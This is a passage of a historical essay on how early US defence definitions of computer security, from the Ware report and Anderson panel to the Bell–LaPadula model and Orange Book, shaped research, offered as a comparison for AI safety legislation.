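# How early US government definitions of computer security shaped research, and what that suggests for AI safety law

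## Shared computers, classified data and the question of influence

Computer security is the protection of computers and their data against misuse. In the United States, the Defense Department and its contractors did much of the founding work. From about 1970 to the 1990s, they concentrated on keeping classified data from users of the same machine who were not cleared to see it. The department wrote this problem into directives and purchasing criteria, paid for research on it, and rated commercial products by how rigorously their makers could show that they had solved it. Legislators are now writing definitions of AI safety into laws and bills, and the older case can help show how an official definition affects a research field. The two cases differ in legal form, since the defence texts were mostly rules for buying and running computers, not statutes.

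### How sharing a computer became a security problem

Computer security became a problem with time-sharing, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). Earlier computers ran jobs in batches, one after another. Users left punched cards at a computer centre and came back for their output. Data from an old job might remain on a tape or disk, but few people worried about it. A time-sharing computer switches rapidly among many users at terminals, so several people's programs and data are in main memory at the same time. By 1963 a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users at once over telephone lines.

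A shared computer needs memory protection, in which the hardware checks that every address a program uses falls within the block of memory assigned to that program. University programmers wanted this check so that one person's bug would not overwrite another person's work. They cared much less whether others could read their files, whereas the main danger with classified data is that unauthorized people will read it.

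Defence sites had traditionally protected computers by keeping the whole system in a guarded place. That stopped working once terminals were scattered over a wide area, as a task force explained in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). Dennis (1966), in *Security in the Computer Environment*, described the stopgaps in a summary of a June 1965 seminar at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California defence contractor whose Q-32 computer had up to 53 time-sharing users. SDC had asked one of its own experts to defeat the machine's memory protection, and he or she found more than a dozen ways to do it. Engineers closed the holes they knew of, but SDC still removed every uncleared user from the system during classified work. It had ordered its next installation with manual switches that could separate the two linked computers, leaving each with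 half the storage and half the terminals. The other remedy was to clear every user for the most secret item on the machine, which still let people see material they had no need to know.

Speakers raised these worries publicly in April 1967, at a session of the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close defence ties. Bernard Peters spoke for the National Security Agency, which rarely let its staff name their employer in public. Peters said that user programs "must be considered to be hostile", and that commercial machines were therefore inadequate if they stopped programs from writing outside their own memory but not from reading outside it. He said the monitor, now called the operating system, had to guard the whole machine, and an appropriate authority had to approve it. To make approval feasible, he wanted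 the critical code confined to a few small, well-tested units. He expected a properly designed monitor to cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimal one.

In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), Ware used "security" for systems holding classified defence information and "privacy" for those holding anything else that needed protection, such as company secrets and personal records. He thought both needed much the same hardware and software but operated in different surroundings. Classified data came with federal rules, fixed categories, disciplined users and a security officer responsible for the system. A business had no such officer and might have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Ware also thought the owner of a private file might tolerate a small leak, whereas unauthorised access to classified files had to be prevented completely.

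Practitioners and historians often date the field from this session and the 1970 task force report. Misa (2016), in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)*, dates it earlier, with evidence that the problem had already come up in SDC's Q-32 and the National Security Agency's RYE system. The earlier date matters for any claim about influence because it places working systems before the official texts.

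### The organisations and the dates

Six bodies recur in the history:

- The Defense Department owned most of the classified data, bought the computers and issued the criteria.
- The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the department's research funder, paid for much of the early work on time-sharing and later for secure operating systems.
- The Air Force, through its Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts, led the research effort in the early 1970s.
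- The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, housed the centre that evaluated products.
- The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, advised federal agencies on buying computers. It is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- MITRE, a federally funded research corporation, gave the Air Force technical advice and developed mathematical models of security.

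| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Ware and Peters speak in Atlantic City; the Defense Department forms a task force under Ware |
| 1970 | The task force delivers the Ware report, in classified form |
| 1972 | A panel under the consultant James Anderson proposes an $8 million research programme to the Air Force |
| 1972–1976 | The Air Force funds mathematical models of security, among them the Bell–LaPadula model at MITRE |
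| 1976 | Air Force funding stops abruptly |
| 1978 | Stephen Walker launches the Defense Department's Computer Security Initiative |
| 1981 | The department sets up an evaluation centre within NSA |
| 1983 | The centre publishes the Orange Book, its criteria for rating products; the department reissues it as a standard in 1985 |
| 1990 | NSA merges the centre's research and evaluation work with its communications security functions |
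| 1999 | Governments sign the Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaces the Orange Book |

### The terms

Security specialists commonly distinguish three aims: confidentiality (preventing improper disclosure of data), integrity (preventing improper alteration of it) and availability (keeping systems usable). MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that "security" chiefly meant confidentiality in defence circles, while banks worried more about integrity. Academic usage could be wider. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discussed guarding stored information against unauthorised use or modification, which covers both confidentiality and integrity.

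Multilevel security means holding data of several classification levels on one computer when some of its users are not cleared for all of it. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to process those missions on its new mainframes without shutting out uncleared users. The Anderson panel later estimated that the lack of multilevel systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

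Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design or a program meets its specification. It was appealing because testing is incomplete. Ware observed that a computer has so many internal states that some will never occur in the machine's lifetime, and no tester can try them all. A proof covers every case, but it shows only that the design or program meets the specification as written.

Assurance means the grounds for believing that a security function works as claimed. For a password check, that means evidence that nobody can get around it. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system is good enough for a stated use. Peters's advice to keep the critical code small helped with both, because a small program is easier to examine and its examiners can more easily convince the official who must certify the system.

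The corresponding field in AI is alignment research, which covers how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and how to check that they do. The checking is the part most like assurance.

### Four routes from a definition to a researcher

Funding is the most direct way for a definition to shape research, because sponsors pay for work on the problem as they have defined it. The evidence would be contracts written in the definition's terms and projects that start and stop when payments do. In 1980 Walker stated his initiative's priority plainly, describing verification as the "single primary technology development activity" it supported. But *Data Security Research at The RAND Corporation* (Turn, Fredrickson and Hollingworth, 1972) describes a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for work on a theoretical foundation for data security. An interest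 in theory is therefore not, by itself, evidence of the Pentagon's influence.

Ratings influence companies directly and research indirectly, through what companies choose to build. Each class in the Orange Book specified required features and a required level of assurance, and a vendor earned no extra credit for solving a problem outside the list. If ratings steered work, features should appear in products soon after a class required them, and should be less common in comparable products that nobody submitted for rating. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later managed a security project at the Digital Equipment Corporation, sees the spread of basic access controls in commercial operating systems as the better case for the scheme's success. However, Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added those controls anyway.

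Legal permission has more force than a rating that only helps sales, because without permission a customer may not put classified data on the machine at all. At the 1965 seminar, Donald Drukey of the contractor SDC told the officials present that the company had talent and money but needed guidance on "how good is good". Gilbert Davis of the Defense Supply Agency replied that the subject was too highly classified to discuss. Drukey also corrected a colleague who had said that SDC unplugged outside users on ARPA's instructions, explaining that ARPA had given no such guidance and SDC had acted out of prudence. Uncertainty about permission can therefore restrict work as much as a rule does. Evidence of this kind of influence would include written rulings, refusals, and designs that engineers changed to win approval.

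Influence through shared vocabulary is the hardest kind to trace. Once researchers adopt an official meaning of "security", they may leave other problems to other fields, or fail to notice them, even when no grant or rating is at stake. Usage was still loose in 1967, when Edward Glaser's *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system*, on an MIT time-sharing system that ARPA helped to fund, treated "privacy" and "informational integrity" as one large problem. Evidence of this influence would be defence terms in the papers and courses of people who had no defence sponsor, especially where the terms suited their problems badly.

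### Would the work have happened anyway?

Research that matches a definition may have followed from it, or both may have answered the same need. The record of the 1960s makes the second possibility a serious one. With ARPA support, SDC built ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that labelled each new file according to the highest classification reached by the job that created it. *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) described the system's controls in print before Ware's task force had reported. Formal verification also had separate origins. In 1968 computer scientists had diagnosed a "software crisis" of unreliable programs, and by 1972 many academics were working on program proof for reasons unrelated to protecting secrets.

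Researchers also influenced officials. SDC had held its 1965 seminar for the Research Security Administrators. By 1967 that group had sent the Defense Department a position paper asking for action, and the Defense Science Board lists the paper among the events that led to the task force. Robert von Buelow, the SDC engineer who had told the seminar about the holes in the Q-32's memory protection, joined the steering group. The task force thanked Clark Weissman, the designer of ADEPT-50, for his contributions. People already doing the research helped write the definition, so the research and the definition would have resembled each other even if the definition had changed nobody's plans.

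Comparing cases where the need was the same but the definition differed can narrow this down. Banks are a poor comparison because they had different worries. European governments are a better one because they also had secrets to keep, but wrote criteria that rated security functions and assurance separately. The loss of a sponsor also provides some evidence. When Air Force support collapsed in 1976, a project to rebuild Multics around a small security core stopped early in its design phase. Walker, then at ARPA, kept related projects going, so the line of research continued under a sponsor with much the same view of the problem.

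### What the evidence can bear

Official texts show what officials asked for and when, but not that researchers read them. The Ware report stayed classified until October 1975 and circulated mainly among defence agencies and contractors, so for its first five years most university researchers could have learned of its ideas only second-hand. Mathematics can prove what follows from a definition of security, and can show that a definition allows insecure systems, but it cannot prove that a definition fits what users need.

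Attempts to build secure systems show what it took to satisfy the definition. Cancelled projects are harder to interpret, since a budget cut, ageing hardware or a change of management alone may have ended one. Evaluation records reliably show which products passed, at what class and in which year, but they omit products that vendors abandoned or never began.

Funding and publication records come closest to measuring research priorities, but in this field they undercount the defence share. They omit classified research, and counts of acknowledgements in published papers miss some NSA funding because, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the agency did not allow its grantees to name it as their sponsor.

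Participants can describe motives that budgets do not record, but they may not have known what was happening around them. Thirteen years after the event, Walker vividly remembered telling NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980 of a plan to put the evaluation centre in the National Bureau of Standards. Inman pounded the desk, vowed to go to the President to stop it, and then offered to house the centre at NSA. But Inman and Walker's superior had already settled the outcome privately. Second-hand memories call for even more caution. *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a mailing-list message about internet history, says that Bell and LaPadula disowned the use of their model as a national requirement. The message suggests how an acquaintance remembers their attitude, but it is weak evidence of what either man thought when the government adopted the model.

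Incidents such as break-ins can show that the official definition left out serious harm. But a broader definition could have led someone to prevent a particular break-in only if researchers at the time had a workable defence.

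## What the official texts counted as security

Between 1970 and 1985, the official texts covered less and less of computer security. The first catalogues nearly every way an installation could leak or fail, and the last is a scale for grading how well an operating system controls access to classified data. The texts give reasons for most of the steps in between, some based on what the military needed and others on what engineers thought they could prove.

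### From the whole installation to one mechanism

Ware's task force, reporting to the Defense Science Board in 1970, divided threats into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and overt physical attack, and excluded only the last from its scope. It looked for weak points in the machine's hardware, software, communication lines, staff and surroundings. An intruder might tap a line, pick up radiation from the circuits, or read the impressions on a used printer ribbon. They might also attach an illegal terminal, cancel a legitimate user's sign-off signal and carry on the session. A maintenance worker could rewire a protection circuit by accident, and even a single-bit error in memory could affect a safeguard.

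The task force took an equally wide view of the harm. Its definition of penetration included manipulating a system to make it "unreliable or unusable" to its legitimate operator. It wanted a secure system to ration its resources so that an intruder could capture only a fixed share of them. In current terms, it cared about availability and integrity as well as confidentiality. It also concluded that software safeguards would not be enough without physical, personnel and administrative ones.

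The later narrowing still began with this report, because the task force sorted systems by whether existing technology could protect them. It thought that technology could already handle outside attack, accidental disclosure, internal subversion and denial of use in a closed environment, where every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines. It considered the technology inadequate for an open environment, which included uncleared users at unprotected terminals. Anyone who accepted this division would conclude that uncleared users were the research problem and that the remaining threats needed only competent management.

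The task force also treated the government's classification rules as fixed, and expected computers to conform to them. Its most urgent request was to relax a different set of rules, the department directives that prohibited resource-sharing systems for classified work, so that contractors and military centres could gain experience with them. It also asked for a technical agent to certify systems, and suggested NSA as one candidate. The department responded in 1972 with Directive 5200.28, which set a uniform policy for protecting classified information in its computers, followed by a manual in 1973.

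The Air Force's panel narrowed the question further. Edward Glaser, who had led the technical panel of Ware's task force, chaired it, and James Anderson wrote up its conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel concluded that the main unsolved problem was the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the operating system. It acknowledged accidental spillage, break-ins at computer sites and intercepted communications, but set them aside because they were common to all systems holding classified information and could be "solved by well understood techniques". At this stage the panel was judging where research was needed, and it did not claim that the other threats lay outside security.

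The panel's evidence for putting the malicious user first came from attempts to break into commercial systems. The panel estimated that someone who knew such a system could find and exploit a flaw within a month, for less than $3,000 in total. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing more than 250 changes to a large operating system, but a second team broke into the repaired version in less than one person-week. The panel added that a failed attack would prove little, since the attackers might have missed the remaining flaws. It wanted a design that someone could show to be complete.

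The design it favoured was the reference monitor. The idea starts from a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or a device. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, for example read it or change it. Every time a program refers to an object, a mechanism looks up the cell and either allows the reference or blocks it. The panel set three conditions for this mechanism:

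- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every reference.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson illustrated the conditions with the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own block of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not check every reference. If the operating system itself was considered the checking mechanism, then that mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already shown that they could subvert it.

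The panel called the software part of such a mechanism the security kernel. Its developers would begin with a mathematical model of the military's rules and prove the model secure. They would then show, at each stage from design to finished program, that their work still agreed with the model. Proof entered the official programme because an officer could not tell from patching or testing when a system was safe to certify.

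Anderson listed the concept's limits. It depended on the system having correctly identified each user, on guards and locks protecting the equipment, on separate protection for the communication lines, and on working hardware. Anderson thought hardware faults had little effect on security except in isolated incidents, whereas Ware's task force had emphasized them. The table of permissions could control who changed a file as well as who read it, so the mechanism was not inherently limited to secrecy. But the panel mostly promised that it would keep people from obtaining classified data without authority, and that computers could then be used more cheaply and freely.

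The panel put the cost of doing without multilevel systems at $100 million a year. It started from roughly $347 million a year for Air Force data processing and estimated that separate machines, extra clearances and similar precautions raised the cost of a system by about 40 percent on average. If spending was 40 percent above what secure systems would have cost, the excess was 347 − 347/1.4, or about $99 million. The result depends heavily on the 40 percent figure, which the panel drew from a range of 10 to more than 100 percent.

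Against this loss, the panel proposed spending $8 million over six years on a secure prototype, including $300,000 for the mathematical model and $7 million for building the prototype itself. The whole plan came to about $29.6 million and also covered encryption equipment and secure terminals, interim repairs to existing systems, and exploratory research on subjects such as networks. The panel gave the kernel approach the leading place in this plan but only a little over a quarter of the money.

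The panel was also openly trying to redirect research. Anderson complained that ARPA-supported projects seemed to follow their principal investigators' interests, without a coherent attack on the Air Force's problem. The panel even suspected that the Ware report had done harm by specifying criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for a secure system. These complaints are good evidence that the panel wanted its definition to steer researchers, but they don't show that researchers followed it.

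### From a mechanism to a scale

In the late 1970s, Walker's initiative needed a way to compare the commercial products it set out to evaluate. The National Bureau of Standards held workshops on auditing and evaluating computer security in 1977 and 1978. One group at the second workshop sketched a set of criteria, and MITRE took on the job of filling in the details. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) offered a scale from 0 to 6. The proposal was one researcher's work and had no official force, but much of it survived into the Orange Book.

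Nibaldi assessed each system on its policy, meaning the access rules it enforced, on the mechanisms that enforced them, and on assurance. The levels rose as follows:

- Level 0 was for systems that gave no grounds for confidence, and for any that nobody had evaluated.
- Level 1 required some credible control over access to files. Nibaldi expected many recent commercial systems to belong here.
- Level 2 required mandatory access control, with labels on users and data.
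- Level 3 required developers to isolate the protective parts of the system and build them by disciplined methods.
- Level 4 required a mathematical proof that the design agreed with a model of the Defense Department's policy.
- Level 5 required a proof that the source code, the program as its authors wrote it, agreed with the design.
- Level 6 extended the analysis to object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code.

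A system received the highest level at which it met every requirement, which makes the scheme an early case of bundled criteria. A company could build a product with great care and prove its code correct, but without mandatory access control the product would stay at level 1. The scheme therefore had no high level suited to a bank or hospital that needed strong assurance but had no use for military labels.

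The scheme also shows how integrity became secondary to secrecy. Nibaldi defined a security policy as a policy on reading objects, and named unauthorised disclosure, rather than unauthorised modification, as the main threat it addressed. Nibaldi suggested, half-jokingly, that people used to paper files probably ignored sabotage because they assumed that all classified information was "available elsewhere in triplicate". Nibaldi referred readers to a separate MITRE report by Kenneth Biba for the integrity problem. Level 2 did include controls on writing, but as part of mandatory controls designed around secrecy.

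The levels covered availability, but it fit awkwardly. Level 2 systems had to share processor time so that no user could lock out the others, and level 5 systems had to share storage fairly too. The higher levels required increasing tolerance of hardware faults. But Nibaldi saw that complete protection against denial of service would require every program on the machine to work correctly, and nobody had a formal model of the problem on which to base a proof. Even at level 5, evaluators would have to rely on testing for this part of the policy. Because the levels rose with the rigour of proof, a harm that nobody could model was hard to place among them. This gave later authors a technical reason to leave availability out, separate from the military's preference for secrecy.

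### The drafts and the final Orange Book

The evaluation centre published its first public draft, known as the Blue Book, in May 1982. Two further drafts followed before the official release in August 1983. The Blue Book already had almost the same structure as the final version, according to Lipner, but it differed from Nibaldi's scheme at both ends. At the lower end, the drafters added a second class for systems without mandatory access control. They recognised that most commercial products had none, and expected companies to begin with what they had and move to higher classes later. The top class, A2, required proof down to the source code and a development team with security clearances.

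The middle of the scale was less settled. The drafters had to decide whether class B1, the lowest with labels, should stop an untrusted program from copying classified data into a file that less cleared people could read. Nibaldi's level 2 had included such a rule. The Blue Book left it out of B1, so a product could have qualified by attaching labels without fully enforcing them. The drafters later restored the rule. Lipner recalls that they did so to spare programmers from having to write an application one way for B1 and another way for B2. People at the centre called B1 the "training wheels" for mandatory access control, which the drafters assumed would soon be everywhere.

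The Blue Book named real or planned systems as examples of each class, such as the Air Force's modified version of Multics for B2. The drafters also removed these examples before the final version, which gave evaluators more discretion because they had to apply the wording without agreed cases for comparison.

The Department of Defense (1985) reissued the criteria as a standard in December 1985, with the following classes.

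| Class | Security functions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D: minimal protection | No required functions; for products that fail to meet a higher class | None |
| C1: discretionary security protection | Login; users decide who may share their files | Tests for obvious ways around the controls |
| C2: controlled access protection | Adds control down to the single user, an audit log of individual actions, and removal of old data before storage is reused | Adds a search for obvious flaws in the isolation of resources and the protection of the log |
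| B1: labelled security protection | Adds labels and mandatory access control | Adds an informal or formal model of the policy, and expert analysis of the design documents and code |
| B2: structured protection | Extends mandatory access control to all system resources; adds a trusted route for logging in | Adds a formal model, a detailed description of the trusted computing base, and a search for covert storage channels |
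| B3: security domains | Adds lists of excluded users, alarms for suspicious events, and secure recovery after a failure | Adds a trusted computing base small and simple enough for thorough analysis, and a search for covert timing channels |
| A1: verified design | No new functions | Adds a formal specification of the design, evidence that it agrees with the model, and formal analysis of covert channels |
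| A2: verified implementation (drafts only) | Not part of the final criteria | Formal verification down to the source code |

As on Nibaldi's scale, a company that offered only discretionary access control could not reach the upper classes, whatever evidence it produced. B3 and A1 differ only in the evidence they require, which shows how much weight the drafters gave to proof.

The drafters turned A2 into a short section on possible systems "beyond class A1". The final text gives only a general reason, that most of the further improvements were "beyond current technology". Nibaldi's proposal helps explain the difficulty. In 1979 even simple proofs about programs took an enormous amount of computer processing, and the available methods could not handle everything that operating systems do, such as running several processes at once. Nibaldi described level 5, the counterpart of A2, as somewhat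 beyond the state of the art, and expected level 6 to remain out of reach throughout the 1980s. The drafters kept source-code proof as a goal for researchers, so the official text set a research agenda as well as a purchasing standard. For A1 they accepted a less formal mapping between the specification and the code.

The Orange Book derives its requirements from three control objectives: security policy, accountability and assurance. The security policy objective calls for a precise statement of intent about "control over access to and dissemination of information". Under the accountability objective, systems that handle classified or other sensitive information "must assure individual accountability" whenever they enforce access rules. Under the assurance objective, systems must be designed to guarantee correct interpretation of the policy and "must not distort the intent of that policy".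 All three objectives concern the access policy, and none requires the data to be accurate or the system to keep running.

One stated purpose of the criteria was to guide manufacturers on which features to build, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". The criteria also covered other aspects of security. Their general description of a secure system includes permission to write, create and delete information as well as to read it, and C1 was meant to stop users from accidentally destroying one another's files. From B1 upwards, testers also had to check that no unauthorised program could leave the trusted computing base unable to respond to other users. But the criteria dropped the denial-of-service policy in Nibaldi's upper levels, along with the requirements for backup hardware. B3 required a system to recover from a failure "without a protection compromise", which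 concerned whether the access controls survived rather than how soon users could get back to work.

Many of the same experts were involved throughout this history. Daniel Edwards of NSA served on the technical panel of Ware's task force and on the Anderson panel, and the Orange Book lists him among its original architects. Anderson served on both bodies and reviewed the Orange Book. The definition therefore narrowed because these experts concentrated on the part of the problem they considered both unsolved and solvable, not because officials discarded a broad definition that experts had given them.

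The Orange Book had limited legal force. Defence organisations had to use it when they evaluated the technical security of computers for classified and other sensitive work, but no law required companies to submit products. Even a rated system needed approval from the official responsible for each installation, who took account of its location, users and data. The official could also consider threats that the rating classes omitted, and other defence rules covered guards, clearances and communications. But companies designed products for the rating, because site approval came later and depended on circumstances they did not control.

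The Department of Defense Computer Security Center supplemented the criteria with other volumes, whose coloured covers gave the *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985) its name. They included 1985 guidance on passwords and on choosing a class for a particular environment, a 1987 interpretation of the criteria for networks, and 1989 guidelines for formal verification systems.

### Why NSA got the evaluation centre

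The National Bureau of Standards had a reasonable claim to host the centre. It had held the workshops that led to the criteria, and Walker's initiative held three public seminars there in 1979 and 1980, each drawing 300 to 350 people. Walker planned to put the centre at the Bureau, but Inman and Walker's superior had privately settled on NSA. In November 1980 Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary responsible for communications and intelligence, sent a proposal to the military services and defence agencies.

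Deputy Secretary of Defense Claytor approved the computer security evaluation centre on 2 January 1981. In *DoD Computer Security Evaluation Center*, Claytor (1981) noted that the replies showed some concern about working relationships inside the centre but no doubt that the department needed one. He made NSA's director responsible for evaluating computer security throughout the department, effective 1 January. NSA was a logical administrative choice because, unlike the National Bureau of Standards, it belonged to the Defense Department and already employed computer security specialists. The choice also meant that an agency whose own work depended on secrecy would interpret the criteria for commercial products.

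The initiative's progress report, which reproduces Claytor's memorandum, also reprints much of the Ware report's account of the problem, including the wiretaps, the trap doors and the unusable systems, and says that this account "remains valid today". Officials therefore still knew about the wider threats when they drafted criteria for a smaller set. The progress report also observes that manufacturers were already making their products more dependable, mainly because they wanted systems that were easier to maintain, and that this trend "was well established before the efforts of the Initiative". It predicts that consistent criteria will influence the trend's direction. The officials who wrote the report had every reason to claim credit, so this admission is strong evidence that some of the improvement would have happened without them.

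### Directives, statutes and the meaning of "sensitive"

Until 1984 the definition applied chiefly within the Defense Department. President Reagan extended its reach that September with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), an order to the executive branch rather than a statute. The directive defined the security of telecommunications and automated information systems as protection against interception, unauthorised electronic access and related "technical intelligence threats", together with measures to ensure authenticity. It covered systems that handled "information of use to an adversary". Apart from the reference to authenticity, the definition was aimed at foreign spying.

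NSDD-145 covered both classified information and unclassified information "the loss of which could adversely affect the national security interest". Reagan made the secretary of defence the government's executive agent in this area and NSA's director the national manager. The directive gave them a role in protecting civilian agencies' systems and encouraged the government to offer advice and help to private companies. In 1987, as Lipner recounts, an interagency committee created under the directive required agencies that processed national security information to use systems of the Orange Book's class C2, with a target date of 1992.

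In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy with a disputed definition of "sensitive" information. It covered unclassified information whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security or "other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, agricultural and law enforcement information, and personal and commercial data that citizens had supplied to the government. The wording was usefully broader than the Orange Book's because it included alteration and destruction, but it also suggested that military and intelligence officials might supervise a great deal of civilian data. Members of Congress, librarians and database companies objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

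Congress settled the immediate dispute with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The Act defined unclassified information as sensitive if "the loss, misuse, or unauthorized access to or modification of" it could harm "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs", or the privacy that the Privacy Act gives individuals. A benefits agency could now treat its payment records as sensitive because altering them would disrupt its work, even if no foreign power would want to read them.

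The Act gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for developing security standards and guidelines for most federal computer systems holding unclassified information. The Bureau was to draw on NSA's technical advice where appropriate, and to use NSA's guidelines to the extent it found them consistent with civilian needs. Each agency had to identify its systems that contained sensitive information, write a security plan for each in proportion to the risk, and train its staff. The Act did not define security or require agencies to buy products with Orange Book ratings. In 1989 the Bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed an agreement with NSA that gave NSA a continuing role in civilian standards through a joint working group with three members from each side.

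President George H. W. Bush brought executive branch policy into line in July 1990 by replacing NSDD-145 with National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42). The directive kept the secretary of defence and NSA's director in their roles, but only for national security systems. These were systems that held classified information, or that served intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, weapons, or other functions critical to military and intelligence missions. Bush kept the earlier definition of systems security, which emphasised interception and unauthorised access. So by 1990 the government had divided the field by type of system. NSA was responsible for national security systems, under a definition that came from communications security, and NIST was responsible for the others, under a statute that also named loss and modification.

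Congress gave a general definition only in 2002, in the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). The Act defined information security as protection from unauthorised "access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity meant guarding against improper modification or destruction, and included authenticity. Confidentiality meant preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy and commercial secrets. Availability meant "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

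FISMA made the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the risk. This duty covered attacks that corrupted an agency's records or shut down its computers, as well as attacks that exposed its secrets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget supervised the agencies, and NIST developed standards for systems outside national security. The Defense Department and the director of central intelligence kept authority over their own most sensitive systems.

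## What the mathematical definition could and could not capture

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the Anderson panel's study, hoped that the mathematical model it called for would raise evaluation above "a mere game of wits with an attacker". According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he expected evaluators to check only that the kernel implemented the model correctly, without having to imagine every possible attack. Much therefore depended on how the model defined security.

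David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE developed the dominant model. The basic concepts in their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) came from general systems theory, which tried to describe systems of all kinds in common mathematical terms. A group at Case Western Reserve University, also funded by the Air Force, developed a similar but simpler model.

### The rules and the theorem

The Bell–LaPadula model treats a computer as moving from one state to the next. A state records which subjects (users and their programs) currently have access to which objects (mainly files). It also includes a table of permissions, like the reference monitor's, and the security level of every subject and object.

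A level consists of a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories, such as nuclear or NATO. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. For example, secret with nuclear and NATO dominates secret with nuclear alone. Top secret with NATO does not dominate secret with nuclear because it lacks the nuclear category, so someone with a top secret NATO clearance may not read a secret nuclear file.

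Each subject has a clearance and a current level, and the clearance must dominate the current level. Someone with a secret clearance can therefore work at the unclassified level when writing an ordinary letter. A state is secure if every current access meets three conditions:

- **Simple security property:** if a subject can view an object, its clearance must dominate the object's level. The usual summary is "no read up".
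- **\*-property (pronounced "star property"):** a subject's current level must dominate the level of any object it reads. If it adds to an object without viewing it, the object's level must dominate the subject's current level. If it can both view and alter an object, the two levels must be equal. The usual summary is "no write down".
- **Discretionary security property:** the table of permissions must allow the access.

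A system is secure if every state it passes through is secure. The Basic Security Theorem reduces this to a check on single steps. A system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and every step both adds no access that would violate any of the three properties and withdraws any existing access that would violate one in the new state. If a file's label rises from secret to top secret, for example, the same step must cut off a reader with only a secret clearance. The proof is by induction: if the starting state is secure and no step can turn a secure state into an insecure one, the system never reaches an insecure state.

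Bell and LaPadula wrote that the importance of this result "should not be underestimated", because it made security relatively simple to maintain. In 1979, Schell went further and told an Air Force audience that a kernel that precisely followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

### How the rules stop a Trojan horse

The \*-property addresses a danger that hardly arises with paper. The military trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified folder, but the officer's computer may run a program that someone else wrote. Daniel Edwards of NSA introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its advertised job while secretly breaking the security rules.

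Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance uses a text editor that a hostile programmer has altered. Whenever the analyst opens a secret file, the editor copies the text into an unclassified file belonging to the programmer, who has no clearance. Discretionary access control does not prevent this, because the analyst has permission to read the secret file and the programmer has given everyone permission to add to the unclassified one. The simple security property does not prevent it either, because the analyst's clearance covers the secret file and the property does not restrict adding text to a file without viewing it.

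The \*-property blocks the copy. The editor must be running at the secret level to read the secret file. It can add text to the programmer's file only if that file's level dominates the editor's, and unclassified does not dominate secret. The system therefore refuses the access without anyone having to inspect the editor's code. This was a considerable achievement, because checking every program on a large machine for hidden functions would have been very hard.

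The protection has a gap because the rule compares only the accesses that a program holds at the same moment. The editor could read the secret file, close it, lower its current level to unclassified and then open the programmer's file. Every state would satisfy the three conditions, but the editor might still have the secret text in memory. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) observed that lowering levels freely is unsafe if programs can remember what they have read, and that the \*-property is stricter than necessary if they cannot. A real system would have to clear the program's memory or forbid the change of level, and the three conditions require neither.

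### Programs that had to break the rule

Some ordinary services cannot work under the \*-property. A print spooler collects documents from many users and places each in the queue for a suitable printer. To handle top secret documents, it must run at the top secret level. It then cannot write to the queues for secret, confidential or unclassified documents, because that would be writing down. A site could install a separate printing path for every level, but it would lose much of the saving that had made a shared computer attractive.

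Bell and LaPadula dealt with this by exempting "trusted subjects" from the \*-property. These were programs that someone had reason to believe would never mix information from different levels. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, traced the exemption to an early MITRE prototype, which had shown that the original rule was too simple.

Because of the exemption, developers had to prove both that the kernel enforced the rules and that every trusted program outside it would behave properly under attack. These programs included the spooler, backup and file-recovery software, and network interfaces. But the model had no rule to replace the \*-property and define proper behaviour for them. The definition therefore created a new research problem, which was how to specify and verify the programs it had to exempt.

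### Information that travels outside the files

A covert channel lets one program signal to another without any access that the model forbids. Butler Lampson of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center introduced the term to the open literature in 1973, in a paper about customers who wanted to stop a computer service from leaking their data. Defence specialists already knew of the problem, but Lampson was not writing about military security, so research on covert channels cannot be credited to the military definition alone.

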